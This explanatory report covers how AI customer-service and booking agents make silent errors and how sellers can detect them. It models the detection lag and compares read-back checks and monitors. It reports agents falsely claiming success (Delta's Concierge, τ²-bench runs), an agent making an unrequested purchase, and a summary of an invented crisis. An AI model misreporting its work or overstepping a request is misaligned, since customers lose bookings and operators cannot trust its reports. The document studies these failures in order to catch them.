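# How many faulty bookings an AI agent makes before a human notices, and how to catch them sooner

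## What a booking agent does and how its errors stay hidden

A booking agent is an AI system that talks to customers and manages their reservations through software tools. The customer makes a request in ordinary language, and a language model interprets it and sends commands to the seller's systems to search for seats, change a date, cancel a trip or pay a refund. No employee approves each step. This saves the seller wages and the customer a wait on the phone, but it also removes the clerk who might have noticed that the wrong flight had been cancelled.

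Airlines' AI agents have only recently begun to change bookings as well as answer questions. Delta Air Lines added its assistant, Concierge, to its app in October 2025, and at launch described that first version as mostly answering questions about flight times, gates and loyalty status. By August 2026, according to Delta's *More control, fewer taps*, Concierge could also rebook passengers after a disruption, cancel a trip, and request the refund or issue a credit in the same chat. American has tested a chat assistant that rebooks customers when weather delays or cancels their flights, and Air India's AI.g helps with cancellations and refunds, according to the air travel blog View from the Wing.

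Airlines differ on whether agents that work for the traveller, such as Meta's Muse, may book flights. On 11 November 2026, United barred them from booking without its permission, citing the risk of exposed credentials and unintended purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. United's contract now forbids such agents to make, modify or service tickets, and the airline says it will cancel their bookings without notice, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Southwest lets people search its flights inside ChatGPT but has them complete the purchase on its own website. Delta and American have signalled that agents can book in certain circumstances, according to Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*. As of late 2026, the sellers' own agents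 therefore face fewer restrictions, and the sellers also hold the records that would show those agents' errors.

### From the request to the confirmation

The simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows the parts of such a system. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which it can reach only through 13 tools, six of which can change the data. The customer cannot see the exchange between the agent and the tools, so everything the customer knows about the booking comes from the agent's messages.

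An invented travel seller will serve for every worked example from here on. One of its customers holds a return ticket, out on Friday and home on Monday, and wants to come home a day later. Her change passes through five forms:

1. The request, in her words: "Can you move my flight home to Tuesday? Keep Friday as it is."
2. The model's reading of it: change the second flight on this reservation from Monday to Tuesday and leave the first alone.
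3. The tool call, a command with named fields for the reservation code, the flight and the new date. The seller's software runs the command and returns a result.
4. The reservation record, the entry in the seller's or supplier's system that decides which seats she actually has.
5. The sentence that tells her what happened: "Your flight home is now on Tuesday, and Friday is unchanged."

An error at any of the four handovers makes the forms after it differ from the forms before it, so any two of the five can disagree. Any of these conflicts can occur without an error message. The tool checks that the command is correctly formatted and the database checks that it can store the entry, but neither can compare the result with what the customer wanted.

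An error can start when the model misreads the request. If it takes "Tuesday" to mean Tuesday of the following week, the call is valid, the record changes to match it, and the confirmation accurately reports that change. A model can also go beyond the request. In an airline conversation from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the agent correctly found that it could not change a simulated customer's basic-economy reservation. It then proposed a separate one-way ticket from New York to Detroit for $54, the customer answered "yes", and the agent booked it. The task required no new booking, and the paper classifies the purchase as an unrequested action. A real seller might dispute that because the customer agreed, but someone who came to change one ticket and ended up with two may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

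An agent can understand a request correctly and still send the wrong command. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on office work, describes an agent that had to switch off a user's automatic email reply. It picked the right one of two accounts and the right tool, but it sent "False" as text where the software needed the logical value false. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success and quoted the stored value as proof. The same mistake could cancel a customer's flight if a travel seller's tool has a yes-or-no field for "cancel the whole trip".

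The result of a tool call can differ from the booking record when two companies' systems have to agree. Suppose the example seller's software accepts the change to Tuesday and passes it to the airline, but the airline never confirms it. The seller's tool has already returned "accepted", while the airline still has the customer booked for Monday.

Finally, the model writes the sentence that tells the user what happened, and nothing forces it to match the booking record. *HINTBench* (2026) uses the label "state false report" for cases where a tool returns a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome, and the agent reports that the job is done. In one of its examples, the agent tells the user that an order went in when it is still a draft. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), which classifies the failures of airline service agents, also covers agents that claim success without having called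 the tool at all.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often such claims occur, using published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents failed 393 of 1,797 airline tasks. In 45% of those failures, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action that the tool history and the final score contradicted. In 38%, the agent admitted that it had not done the job, and the rest were ambiguous. Roughly one airline run in ten therefore ended with a false claim of success. This figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of a live seller, because the customers were simulated and the models date from around the end of 2025. Across all the service tasks, the share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking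 tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Tools that only look things up can mislead a customer too. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied live data services that return an empty result instead of signalling a problem. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on an empty result. The agents tried another search term in 11 of those 94 and never recovered an answer. Most responses hedged, but 28% of these silent failures ended in a flat statement that nothing existed, and 12% in an invented figure. Similarly, a travel agency's AI agent could tell a customer that Tuesday is full because it searched with the wrong airport code.

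### The Delta cancellation of August 2026

The clearest public example from a working airline involves Delta's Concierge assistant. On 3 August 2026, Colleen McCarthy complained on X that it had cancelled her flight home after saying that it would not. According to View from the Wing, she had used miles to book a return ticket between New York and Los Angeles, and wanted to cancel the outbound flight, DL752, but keep DL938 back to New York. Concierge told her that it had cancelled the first flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked".

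The refund confirmation she posted lists both flights. Delta had returned the full 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes, and the refund number field read "null", a programmer's term for an empty value. By her account, Delta's reservations staff then told her they could not restore the trip and that a new one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much.

The confirmation matched the customer's request, but the reservation record was different. She could see only the confirmation, so the error was hidden from her. A read-back, meaning a query of the reservation record after the agent acts and before it replies, should have shown that the flight home was missing from the booking.

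The only diagnosis of the cause comes from the blog View from the Wing. A return trip looks like two flights to the passenger but can be a single ticket with two coupons, and the airline may have to reissue and reprice the ticket to drop one of them. The blog suggests that Concierge sent a cancellation for the full ticket, or that Delta's systems treated its request as one, and that the model then described what the customer wanted without checking what had happened. It adds that the higher price may have been correct under Delta's fare rules, in which case the fault was refunding the ticket before quoting that price.

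All this rests on one customer's account, her screenshots and a blogger who had no access to Delta's logs. Delta does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint. Its announcement, dated 10 August by the aviation magazine Airways, opened Concierge to every loyalty member. A staged rollout had already reached more than half of the app's users by 10 July, according to PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026). Delta's announcement does not mention McCarthy, but it includes a short note that Concierge "only supports full-itinerary cancellations".

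That note is consistent with the receipt. If the same limit applied a week earlier, the agent could not have done what she asked, and any cancellation it made would have cancelled both flights. That would explain the record but not what the agent told her, since it could have said that it lacked the right tool. There is also no public count of how many other customers asked Concierge to cancel one half of a trip.

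### Loud and silent failures

Engineers would call the Delta error silent. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) distinguishes loud from silent failures in the gateways that pass requests between applications and the companies that run language models. A loud failure produces a signal that ordinary monitoring picks up, such as a crash, a timeout or an error code, and an engineer learns of it within minutes. A silent failure returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, and passes every health check even though the content is wrong. It lasts until a person happens to notice it.

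Both kinds of error can occur in the same booking system. In Yao and colleagues' simulated airline, the booking tool returns "Error: payment not found" if the agent enters a payment method that is not on the customer's profile. The agent also has to work out from the policy how many bags to charge for, based on the customer's membership tier and cabin, but the tool accepts whatever number the agent enters.

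Even when a tool returns an error message, people may not learn of the problem. The message goes to the agent, which may still tell the customer that nothing went wrong. The seller has the error in its logs, but someone has to look for it.

Errors also stay hidden more easily when the customer can't check the agent's work. Advani found that false claims of success made up only 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently, against 45% in the airline tasks. Advani acknowledges that one telecom domain with 15 such cases is not enough to prove that checking made the difference. Real airline passengers can often look up their booking in an app, but they have little reason to after a clear confirmation.

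### Isolated, repeated and spreading faults

How many bookings go wrong before anyone notices depends a good deal on what links one error to the next. Some errors are isolated. For example, a customer of the invented seller has two hotel stays under the same name, and the agent moves the wrong one, but the next customer with two stays may get perfect service. Human clerks often make errors like this. View from the Wing describes a Delta employee who voided a passenger's whole ticket, including the return, while adjusting it.

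A repeated fault affects every similar request, because its cause is in the software or the instructions. This differs from human error, as the blog points out: "A defective AI workflow can damage thousands identically." Suppose an update at the invented seller swaps the day and the month in the tool call. Every customer who asks for 4 December, written 4/12, gets 12 April. Customers who ask for 20 December get an error, since there is no twentieth month, so only some of the affected requests reveal the defect. The Delta case may also be a repeated fault, if every request to cancel half a trip met the same limit, but one complaint isn't enough to tell.

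To outsiders, a repeated fault tends to appear as similar reports from unrelated people. Complex's *Racing to Your Gate?* describes two American Airlines travellers who separately found that an automated system had moved them off connections they could still have caught. The system predicts missed connections and does not converse with anyone, so it gave no false confirmation to reassure them, and they found out on the way to the gate.

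In a spreading fault, a wrong entry in the agent's memory or context (the text the model works from) causes errors in later conversations. Suppose the seller's agent saves a false note that a hotel allows free cancellation until the day of arrival. The agent then repeats the error to every guest who asks, and if it saves its own answers as further notes, the error can spread to its answers about other hotels in the same chain. Correcting one guest's booking does not remove the note.

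The nearest documented cases come from Pandey and Singh, though they concern gateways, not booking agents. Their test system kept conversation histories in a shared store. It preserved context almost perfectly with five conversations running at once, but its score fell to about 28% with 100, because simultaneous requests overwrote one another and the model received fragments of other people's conversations. Every request still returned the success code. In another case, a bug ran the details of separate tool calls together and the application saved the garbled text in its history. Nothing failed until the next turn, and the resulting error led the developers to look for a network problem. A false note in a booking agent's long-term memory would probably spread in the same way, though this is an inference from these cases.

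### Counting the faults

A faulty interaction is a conversation that leaves the booking, the payment or the customer's understanding of them wrong. Wrongly telling a customer that Tuesday is full is therefore a fault, even though no record changes. If the agent says it cannot make a change and hands the customer over to a person, the interaction is not faulty, even if the customer is annoyed. *No Action Without a NOD* similarly distinguishes agents that corrupted the database from agents that rightly refused.

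The detection lag is the time from the first faulty interaction to the moment a customer or employee recognises the fault. Faults before detection are the faulty interactions completed by then.

The invented seller handles 2,000 booking interactions a day. Normally 1% of them, or 20 a day, are faulty. After a bad software change, the rate rises to 3%, or 60 a day. If someone notices the fault three days after the change, there have already been 180 faulty interactions, compared with 60 at the old rate. The total keeps rising by 60 a day after that, until the seller stops the agent or fixes the change.

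## Estimating how many faulty bookings pass before anyone notices

A search of the web, news reports and research papers found no published count of the faulty interactions that a booking agent, or any other customer service agent, completed before a person noticed. The nearest case is the Delta cancellation. To work out the number there, Delta would need to know when Concierge first mishandled a request to cancel half a trip, how many such requests followed, and when an employee understood the problem. The number of customers exposed was also growing fast. In June, according to View from the Wing, Delta's marketing chief said that Concierge had reached 5% of app users. By 10 July more than half of them were using it, so a fault present all along could have affected about ten times as many people a day as in June.

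The lack of published counts does not show that such faults are rare. Pandey and Singh argue in *FailureAtlas* that silent failures rarely appear in issue trackers or post-mortems (the reviews engineers write after an incident) because most companies have no way to detect them.

A seller can still estimate the number if it knows how many faulty bookings the agent makes a day, what share of them customers report, and how long a report takes to reach someone who understands it.

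### From the first fault to the first report

Let q be the probability that a faulty interaction leads to a report that someone at the seller reads and recognises as the agent's error. Most faults may go unreported, so the agent can make many before a customer reports one.

Let E be the average number of faulty bookings the agent makes, up to and including the first one that a customer will report. The customer will report a given fault with probability q, and the count then stops. Otherwise, with probability 1 − q, the count starts again with the next fault. So E = 1 + (1 − q)E, which gives E = 1/q. If customers report 5% of faults, the first fault that anyone will report is on average the 20th. The number varies widely. Half the time it is the 14th or earlier, and about one time in twenty it is the 59th or later.

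The customer with that booking does not complain at once, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. If it makes r faulty bookings a day and the report takes D days to arrive, another r × D faults accumulate on the way:

faults before detection = 1/q + r × D

If the invented seller's 20 faults a day all have the same cause, q is 5% and the delay is 10 days, the agent takes one day and 20 faults to make the one that leads to a complaint. It makes another 200 before the complaint arrives, so the seller learns of the problem on day 11, after 220 faults.

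One complaint may not alert staff to the problem, because they can easily put a single wrong date down to a slip or a confused customer. If they need three reports to see a pattern, the agent has to make 3/q faults, or 60, for three of the affected customers to complain, and the total rises to 260 faulty bookings over 13 days.

At 2 faults a day, the count falls to 20 + 20 = 40, but detection takes 20 days because the agent needs 10 days to make 20 faults. A rarer fault therefore does less total damage but goes unnoticed for longer. After the bad software change, at 60 faults a day, the agent makes 20 + 600 = 620 faults in a little over 10 days, compared with about 207 in the same time at the old rate. Tripling the error rate nearly triples the damage but brings the first report forward by only 16 hours.

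Real agents can work on a much larger scale. Ryanair's AI handles 120,000 customer chats a day, according to PYMNTS's *Ryanair’s AI Resolves 80% of Customer Chats Without Humans*, which cites an Amazon Web Services case study. If 1% of those chats had the same fault (an invented rate, not a figure for Ryanair) and nobody noticed for 10 days, there would be 12,000 faulty chats.

The formula works for a repeated fault, where one report can lead staff to the cause of all the others. If the invented seller's 20 daily faults are unrelated, staff learn of only one wrong booking from the first report, and the other 219 stay wrong. The formula also applies only if the seller waits for customers to complain. Staff who read a sample of conversations might find the fault sooner.

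### When customers complain at different speeds

A fixed delay is unlikely in practice, though it simplifies the arithmetic. Some customers check their booking the same evening, and others first look at it in the airport. Among the customers who will complain, the one with the earliest faulty booking may therefore not be the first to report a problem. Someone whose booking went wrong three days later may report it sooner because they checked it immediately.

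Suppose that delays still average 10 days but follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and a few are very long. About 10% of reports then arrive within a day, half within a week, and one in twenty takes longer than a month. If faults occur at random at a steady rate, the average number of reports received by day t is

qr × [t − D(1 − e^(−t/D))]

If M is this number, the chance that no report has arrived by day t is e^(−M). Adding up that chance over all days gives the average wait. That wait is 4.3 days for the invented seller, by which time the agent has made about 87 faults instead of 220.

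| Faults a day | Reports needed | Every report takes 10 days | Delays vary, averaging 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40 faults, 20 days | 34 faults, 17 days |
| 20 | 1 | 220 faults, 11 days | 87 faults, 4.3 days |
| 20 | 3 | 260 faults, 13 days | 172 faults, 8.6 days |
| 60 | 1 | 620 faults, 10.3 days | 144 faults, 2.4 days |

Variation in how long customers take to complain speeds up detection most when many complaints are pending at once, because one of them is likely to arrive quickly. At 2 faults a day, the faults affect a customer who will complain only once every 10 days, so a later customer seldom complains before the first one does.

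Whether the delay is fixed or varied also affects what a seller should try to improve. With 20 faults a day and a fixed delay, doubling the share of customers who report a fault only cuts the count from 220 to 210, while halving the delay cuts it to 120. With varied delays, the two improvements help about equally. Doubling the share cuts the count from 87 to 60, and halving the average delay cuts it to 64.

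### How many wronged customers complain

A fault leads to a useful report only if the customer notices it, decides to complain, and reaches someone who recognises what went wrong. The probability of a useful report, q, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If 60% of customers notice, 15% of those complain, and 55% of the complaints reach such a person, q is about 5%. The 60% and 55% are invented, but there is some evidence for the 15%.

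The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), surveyed 3,500 adults in October 2025. Of the 1,186 who had a problem on their most recent journey by air, 15% complained, according to the CAA's *Flying in 2025 and beyond*. The share who complained was 29% after a cancellation or diversion and 14% after a delay. Of the 174 people who complained, 56% went to the airline and 28% to the travel agency or booking platform (respondents could name more than one).

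Multiplying these figures gives about 8% of problems reported to the airline and 4% to the agency or platform, close to the 5% in the example. These rates are only a rough guide to booking errors. The most common problem in the survey was a crowded airport, which few people would report to a travel agency, and passengers who booked directly had no agency to complain to. A passenger who finds she has no seat has a much stronger reason to complain, but she may well complain to the airline even if a travel seller's AI agent made the mistake. The seller will then learn of it only if the airline passes the complaint on.

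Complaint rates also vary widely between surveys. In an earlier wave of the CAA's survey, reported by International Airport Review, 51% of those with a travel issue said they did not complain, which suggests that up to half did. The most common reason for not complaining formally was that people did not expect anything to change. A difference this large between surveys probably comes more from how they defined a complaint than from how passengers behaved. For the invented seller, with its fixed 10-day delay, raising q from 5% to 50% would reduce the number of faulty bookings only from 220 to 202. At 2 faults a day, the same change would cut the wait from 20 days to 11.

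Surveys of complaints leave out customers who never learn that anything went wrong. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that Tuesday is full, the customer will probably fly on another day and think no more about it. If only one such fault in 200 leads to a report, the invented seller's agent makes 400 of them over 20 days, even with the same 10-day delay. A seller should therefore estimate q separately for each type of fault, because an average would be too high for the faults that customers cannot see.

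### Complaints that reach nobody

A complaint helps only if someone at the seller reads it. In the United States, 43% of complaints on social media "vanish into the algorithmic ether", up from 32% in 2022, according to Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025).

An AI-staffed helpline can also stop a complaint. Baker's article for the British consumer organisation Which?, *Booking.com replaces customer service staff with AI*, describes a customer who lost €2,025 to fraudsters while trying to book a Swiss chalet. She phoned Booking.com, and an AI agent suggested that she report the listing through the website or app. Weeks later she had heard nothing more. Booking.com denies that it is replacing its customer service with AI and says it connects callers to a person when necessary.

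Her case concerned fraud, not an agent's error, but a customer with a faulty booking might have to call the same number. If that customer explains the problem to an AI agent that can't recognise it and doesn't pass it on, the seller will have the complaint in its call records but still won't know about the fault.

CX Foundation (2026), a customer service site, discusses a Facebook support agent that invented a ticket number and could not hand the case to a person. A false ticket number can do extra harm because a customer who thinks her case is open may wait for an answer instead of complaining again.

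Companies may record these blocked complaints as successes. Microsoft says in a customer story that Air India's AI.g handles about 40,000 queries a day with a 97% success rate, and explains that only 3% go on to a human agent. By that measure, customers who give up or leave with a false confirmation count as successes. The success rate would rise if a software change made AI.g worse at passing on complaints.

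Complaints can also stall even when the company replies. Baker describes a property owner in Cornwall who found a fraudulent copy of his holiday flat on Booking.com in May and reported it at once. Booking.com replied weeks later that he had not proved he owned the property. The first deceived guests arrived shortly after his report, and the listing stayed up for more than four months, until Which? stepped in. Baker does not say whether AI handled the report. If the invented seller left a repeated fault unfixed for four months after the first report, the agent would make about 2,400 more faulty bookings. The delay in the formula therefore has to include both the time a customer takes to complain and the time the company takes to act.

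### How far ahead people book

A wrong date may go unnoticed until check-in, when the airline cannot find the passenger on that day's flight. The delay then depends on how far ahead people book. In *Travel the World*, Djuric, Grbovic and colleagues at Yahoo (2016) studied more than 25 million travel receipts from early 2015. They found that travellers booked half of their flights around 30 days ahead, half of their short hotel stays around 20 days ahead and half of their car rentals 10 days ahead.

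More recent hotel figures are of similar size. Hotel guests booked an average of 32 days ahead in 2025, according to SiteMinder's *Shoulder seasons challenge peak periods as year-round hotel demand strengthens in 2025*, which draws on more than 130 million bookings made through the company's platform. Cloudbeds found an average of 40 days across 90 million bookings, according to Hospitality Today's *The booking window is not a commitment. It's a placeholder* (2026). Both averages probably exceed the typical guest's lead time, because a few people book many months ahead.

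With a fixed delay of 30 days, the invented seller's agent would make 620 faulty bookings before the first complaint. Last-minute travellers shorten the wait. In the Yahoo data, about 22% of flight bookings were for departures within a week. Suppose these departures are spread evenly over the week and customers who complain do so on the day they travel. With 20 faults a day and q at 5%, there is a 54% chance that the first complaint arrives within seven days, by which time the agent has made 140 faulty bookings.

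That chance depends on how early the seller's customers book. In the Yahoo data, only 10% of Ryanair's bookings were made in the week before departure, compared with 35% of US Airways'. The same calculation gives a 30% chance of a complaint in the first week with Ryanair's customers and 71% with US Airways'. A seller of early-booked holidays may wait much longer to hear about a wrong date than one that serves business travellers.

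Searches for trips 7 to 13 days away rose by 25% in a year, according to Expedia figures for January to March 2026 reported in Travelpress' *Expedia Group data reveals travellers booking closer to departure in 2026* (2026). If bookings followed the same trend, people would notice wrong dates a little sooner.

Lead times vary as widely as the second method of calculation requires. Katz, Needleman and Medina (2026), in *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions*, analysed Airbnb bookings in a large North American region from 2019 to 2025. They fitted three standard distributions to the lead times of the nights booked on each day. The gamma fitted best on 61% of days and the Weibull on 38%. The exponential is the simplest case of both, so it is a reasonable first choice for faults that are discovered on arrival. A seller with good records would do better to use its own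 lead times.

Lead times are a poor guide to when someone will notice some other faults. They are measured from the original booking, but customers often make changes closer to the trip. The invented customer who moves her flight home to Tuesday might be leaving that same week. A wrong refund has little to do with the travel date, and the customer may notice it on a card statement weeks after the trip.

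### Silent failures in one working agent

There are few measurements of how long an agent's faults stay hidden. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports some from a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026. The assistant carried out about 40 scheduled jobs, kept a store of notes, and sent its owner summaries and answers through WhatsApp and Discord.

Wu collected the 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026 that affected the live system, included a period in which something was wrong while every automated indicator looked healthy, and had a completed post-mortem. Each post-mortem gives the chain of causes and a reconstructed timeline, precise to the minute where the logs allowed it.

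The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file that the surrounding software reserved for a control function. The note switched that function on, and the model began answering every message with a code word. The software removed the code word before delivery, so the user received nothing, although each component was working as designed.

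The 60-day case was a failed backup. The operating system had denied the backup job access to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal.

Another incident resembles a booking agent's false confirmation more closely. A fault put error messages among the notes that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the system delivered this to the user as a routine summary.

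A person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the failures, typically because a summary looked shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of pieces of code) and 827 further checks, which kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu later audited the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. As Wu acknowledges, this comparison understates how well the tests work, because faults they caught never became silent incidents and so were not in the study.

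In Wu's experience, finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. Ordinary bugs tended to show up at the next run, and complicated code was not the main reason failures went unnoticed for a long time. The longest-lasting failures lay between components that each worked correctly, such as a backup job and the operating system's permission rules. At a travel seller, the equivalent would be a change that the seller's software accepts but the airline never confirms.

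At 20 faulty interactions a day, a problem that goes unnoticed for 13 hours would cause about 11 of them, and one that goes unnoticed for 60 days would cause 1,200. These figures show how wide the range can be, but they aren't predictions for a real seller. Wu's assistant had one owner, who routinely read its output every day and later set aside half an hour a week to look for problems. A booking agent's customers each see only their own conversation, and there may be no employee who reads any of them. But a repeated fault in a booking agent affects many people, any of whom might notice it.

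Wu's classification of the incidents also lacks an independent check. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran the system, wrote the post-mortems and sorted the failures into types. Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The 70% figure comes from a table of "qualitative shares", and Wu warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

The study could include only failures that someone eventually found. The assistant had been running for only about three months, so no failure in the data could have gone unnoticed for longer than that. A seller that uses Wu's figures to plan for the worst case should not treat 60 days as the maximum.

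## Checking each booking while it is being made

A seller can usually check the reservation record a few seconds after the agent changes it. If the record conflicts with the customer's request, the seller can act before the customer leaves the chat instead of waiting for a complaint.

Such a check also detects a repeated fault sooner. In the formula for faults before detection, 1/q + r × D, the check replaces the customer's report, so q becomes the check's catch rate (the share of faulty interactions it flags) and D becomes the time an employee takes to read the alert. With a catch rate of 60% and an employee who reads the alert within an hour, the invented seller's agent makes two or three faulty bookings before detection, compared with 220 when the seller relies on complaints. This assumes that the check catches 60% of cases of this particular fault. A check could also average 60% by always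 catching some kinds of fault and never catching others, and if it never catches this one, the seller still has to wait for complaints.

### Reading the record back

Take the invented customer who wants to fly home on Tuesday instead of Monday and keep her Friday flight. A read-back of her change has five steps:

1. Extract the request. Before the agent acts, the seller's software stores what she wants as named fields: the flight home moves from Monday to Tuesday, the Friday flight and the passenger's name stay the same, and she will pay up to a stated amount. It also saves a copy of the current record.
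2. Act. The agent sends the command that changes the flight.
3. Query the record. The software sends a new query to the system that decides which seats she has, which for a flight is usually the airline's. The reply to the command is not enough, because "accepted" may mean only that the seller's software has passed the change on.
4. Compare the new record with the stored request and the saved copy, item by item.
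5. Word the confirmation from the record. The software fills in the date, flight number and price, and the language model writes only the sentence around them. If any item conflicts, the agent says that it could not confirm the change and hands the case to an employee.

The comparisons in step 4 expose different faults:

| Item | What the software compares | A fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
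| Dates | The full date in the record and the date requested | The record has 12 April, and the customer asked for 4 December |
| Names | Every passenger before and after the change | A child has dropped off a family's ticket |
| Flight segments | Every flight before and after, apart from those she asked to change | The flight home has disappeared |
| Price | The price in the record and the price quoted | The agent quoted the fare without the bag |
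| Charges | The money taken or returned and the amount agreed | The customer has paid twice |

Comparing the flight segments would have exposed the Delta error, because Colleen McCarthy's flight home had disappeared from the record. A check for only the requested change would have passed the booking, because the outbound flight had been removed as requested. A read-back therefore has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change. The full refund was a second sign of the error, since a passenger keeping half her trip should not get all her money back.

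Ordinary software, not the agent, should make these comparisons. The agent in *OfficePrism* that failed to switch off an automatic email reply looked at the stored setting but missed that the value was text. A program that compared the value's type as well as its appearance would have found the mismatch.

The stored request should come from the customer's words, not from the tool call. For example, the invented update swaps the day and month in tool calls, so a request for 4 December becomes a booking for 12 April. If the software has stored "4 December" from the conversation, the read-back shows a mismatch for the first affected customer. If it has copied the date from the tool call, it compares 12 April with 12 April and misses the fault.

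A read-back finds an error only after the agent has made it. According to McCarthy, Delta's staff could not restore her trip, so a read-back would have spared her the false confirmation but not the loss of her seat. Some suppliers' systems can price a change before carrying it out. The seller can then compare the quote with the request before the change is made, and a rule can block the command if the quote shows a refund for both flights.

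*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that it helps to look at the record between changes. It analyses runs of τ²-bench, the simulated customer service tasks that Advani also used, and compares points in the runs that its monitor had grouped as similar. The estimated chance that a run would fail within three more steps was 10% where the agent had looked something up since its last change, and 31% where it had made two changes in a row without a look-up. Skipping the look-up may not have caused the failures, because an agent that is already confused may also be more likely to skip it.

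### Duplicate charges, missing steps and late confirmations

A payment tool can time out after the airline has taken the money. The agent then tries again, and the customer pays twice. Each payment looks correct on its own, so the software has to count them. It can give each request a number and reuse it on retries, so that the payment system can detect the repeat. After the action, it counts the charges and active bookings under that number. A date change should leave the customer with the same number of bookings. The same count would have flagged the unrequested ticket to Detroit in *CUEing User Simulators*.

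To find missing steps, the seller lists what each type of request requires. For a date change, the agent has to find the reservation, price the new flight, tell the customer the price, get her agreement, send the change and collect any difference. The software searches the log for every step on the list. This catches an agent that claims success without calling the tool, a failure that *No Action Without a NOD* describes. The software should also check the order of the steps, so that it flags an agent that refunds an old ticket before quoting the new price, as Concierge may have done.

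Bookings are harder to check when the supplier doesn't confirm them at once. If a hotel takes an hour to confirm a room, a read-back after five seconds can't show whether the booking succeeded or failed. The software needs a third status, "requested but not confirmed", and the agent should tell the customer that this is the status. The software then repeats the read-back at intervals, sends the confirmation once the supplier's record shows the booking, and alerts an employee if a deadline passes first.

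Suppose the invented seller sets the deadline at two hours, and a bad update stops 60 date changes a day from reaching the airline. The agent will have mishandled about six of them by the time the first deadline passes. A shorter deadline would reveal the fault sooner but raise more false alarms about slow suppliers. If 500 bookings a day need a supplier's confirmation and 99% of normal confirmations arrive within two hours, the two-hour deadline already produces about five false alarms a day.

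### How τ-bench grades an airline agent

The τ-bench tests compare records in a similar way, but with an answer key. For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote out the changes that a correct agent would make to the simulated airline's database. After the conversation, a program compares the agent's final database with the one those changes produce. Any difference counts as a failure, so an agent that moves the right flight but also adds an unrequested bag fails. The program also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund.

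In the τ²-bench runs that Advani analysed, the agents passed 78% of the airline tasks. Because a single pass may be luck, τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all k attempts. An agent with a 78% chance on every task would succeed four times in a row only 37% of the time. Real agents should do somewhat better, since they pass some tasks almost every time.

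Advani found false claims of success in about 177 airline runs. Even if all 1,404 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about one claim in nine was false, so closing messages are a poor measure of how well an agent works.

Sellers cannot grade live conversations this way because nobody has written out the correct result of each customer's request. A read-back uses the extracted request instead, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the extraction.

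An agent can also break the rules and still leave the final database correct. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of τ²-bench's retail tasks against five rules from the shop's policy. One rule says an agent may cancel only pending orders, and another says it may send refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark graded as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, and six of those broke the refund rule. In five of the 21, the shop's software never blocked the forbidden step.

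In one retail task, a customer preferred an exchange to a return if the shop could not do both. Two agents broke the same rule about the status of her order. One made the exchange first and passed the database check, while the other started with the return, which blocked the exchange, and failed. A read-back alone would not catch the first agent's error, and the same error might give the next customer the wrong result.

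### Fixed checks, a statistical monitor and an LLM judge

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares fixed checks with a statistical monitor on the same agent runs. The whole study covers 2,823 recorded runs. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and small open models (Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). Some failures arose naturally, and Dubey introduced others on purpose, including corrupted tool results, endless loops, chains of tool errors and sudden changes of goal.

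The main fixed checks are short programs that work without training, a threshold or the correct answer. A totals check uses the tool results to recalculate any total the agent states. At a travel seller, it would add up the fare, bags and taxes and compare the sum with the price in the confirmation. A required-steps check confirms that the agent made every call the task needs. Another program tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return, which might have caught the refund number "null" on McCarthy's receipt.

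The statistical monitor learns what a normal step looks like from runs without faults, using the text of each step, the model's confidence in its words and the tools the model calls. At each step, it predicts the next one, then measures how far the actual next step differs from the prediction. It adds these differences to a running total, using a method called CUSUM, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold.

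Dubey also tested an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed a labelled subset of the recorded runs, with 161 different prompts. The last two columns of the table apply Dubey's rates to the invented seller, which has 20 faulty and 1,980 sound interactions a day.

| Method | Failures caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faults caught a day at the invented seller | False alarms a day at the invented seller |
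|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals check | 60% | 0 of 63 | 12 | 0 |
| Totals and required-steps checks | 96% | 0 of 63 | 19 | 0 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) | 11 | 346 |
| LLM judge | 54.8% | 5.2% | 11 | 103 |

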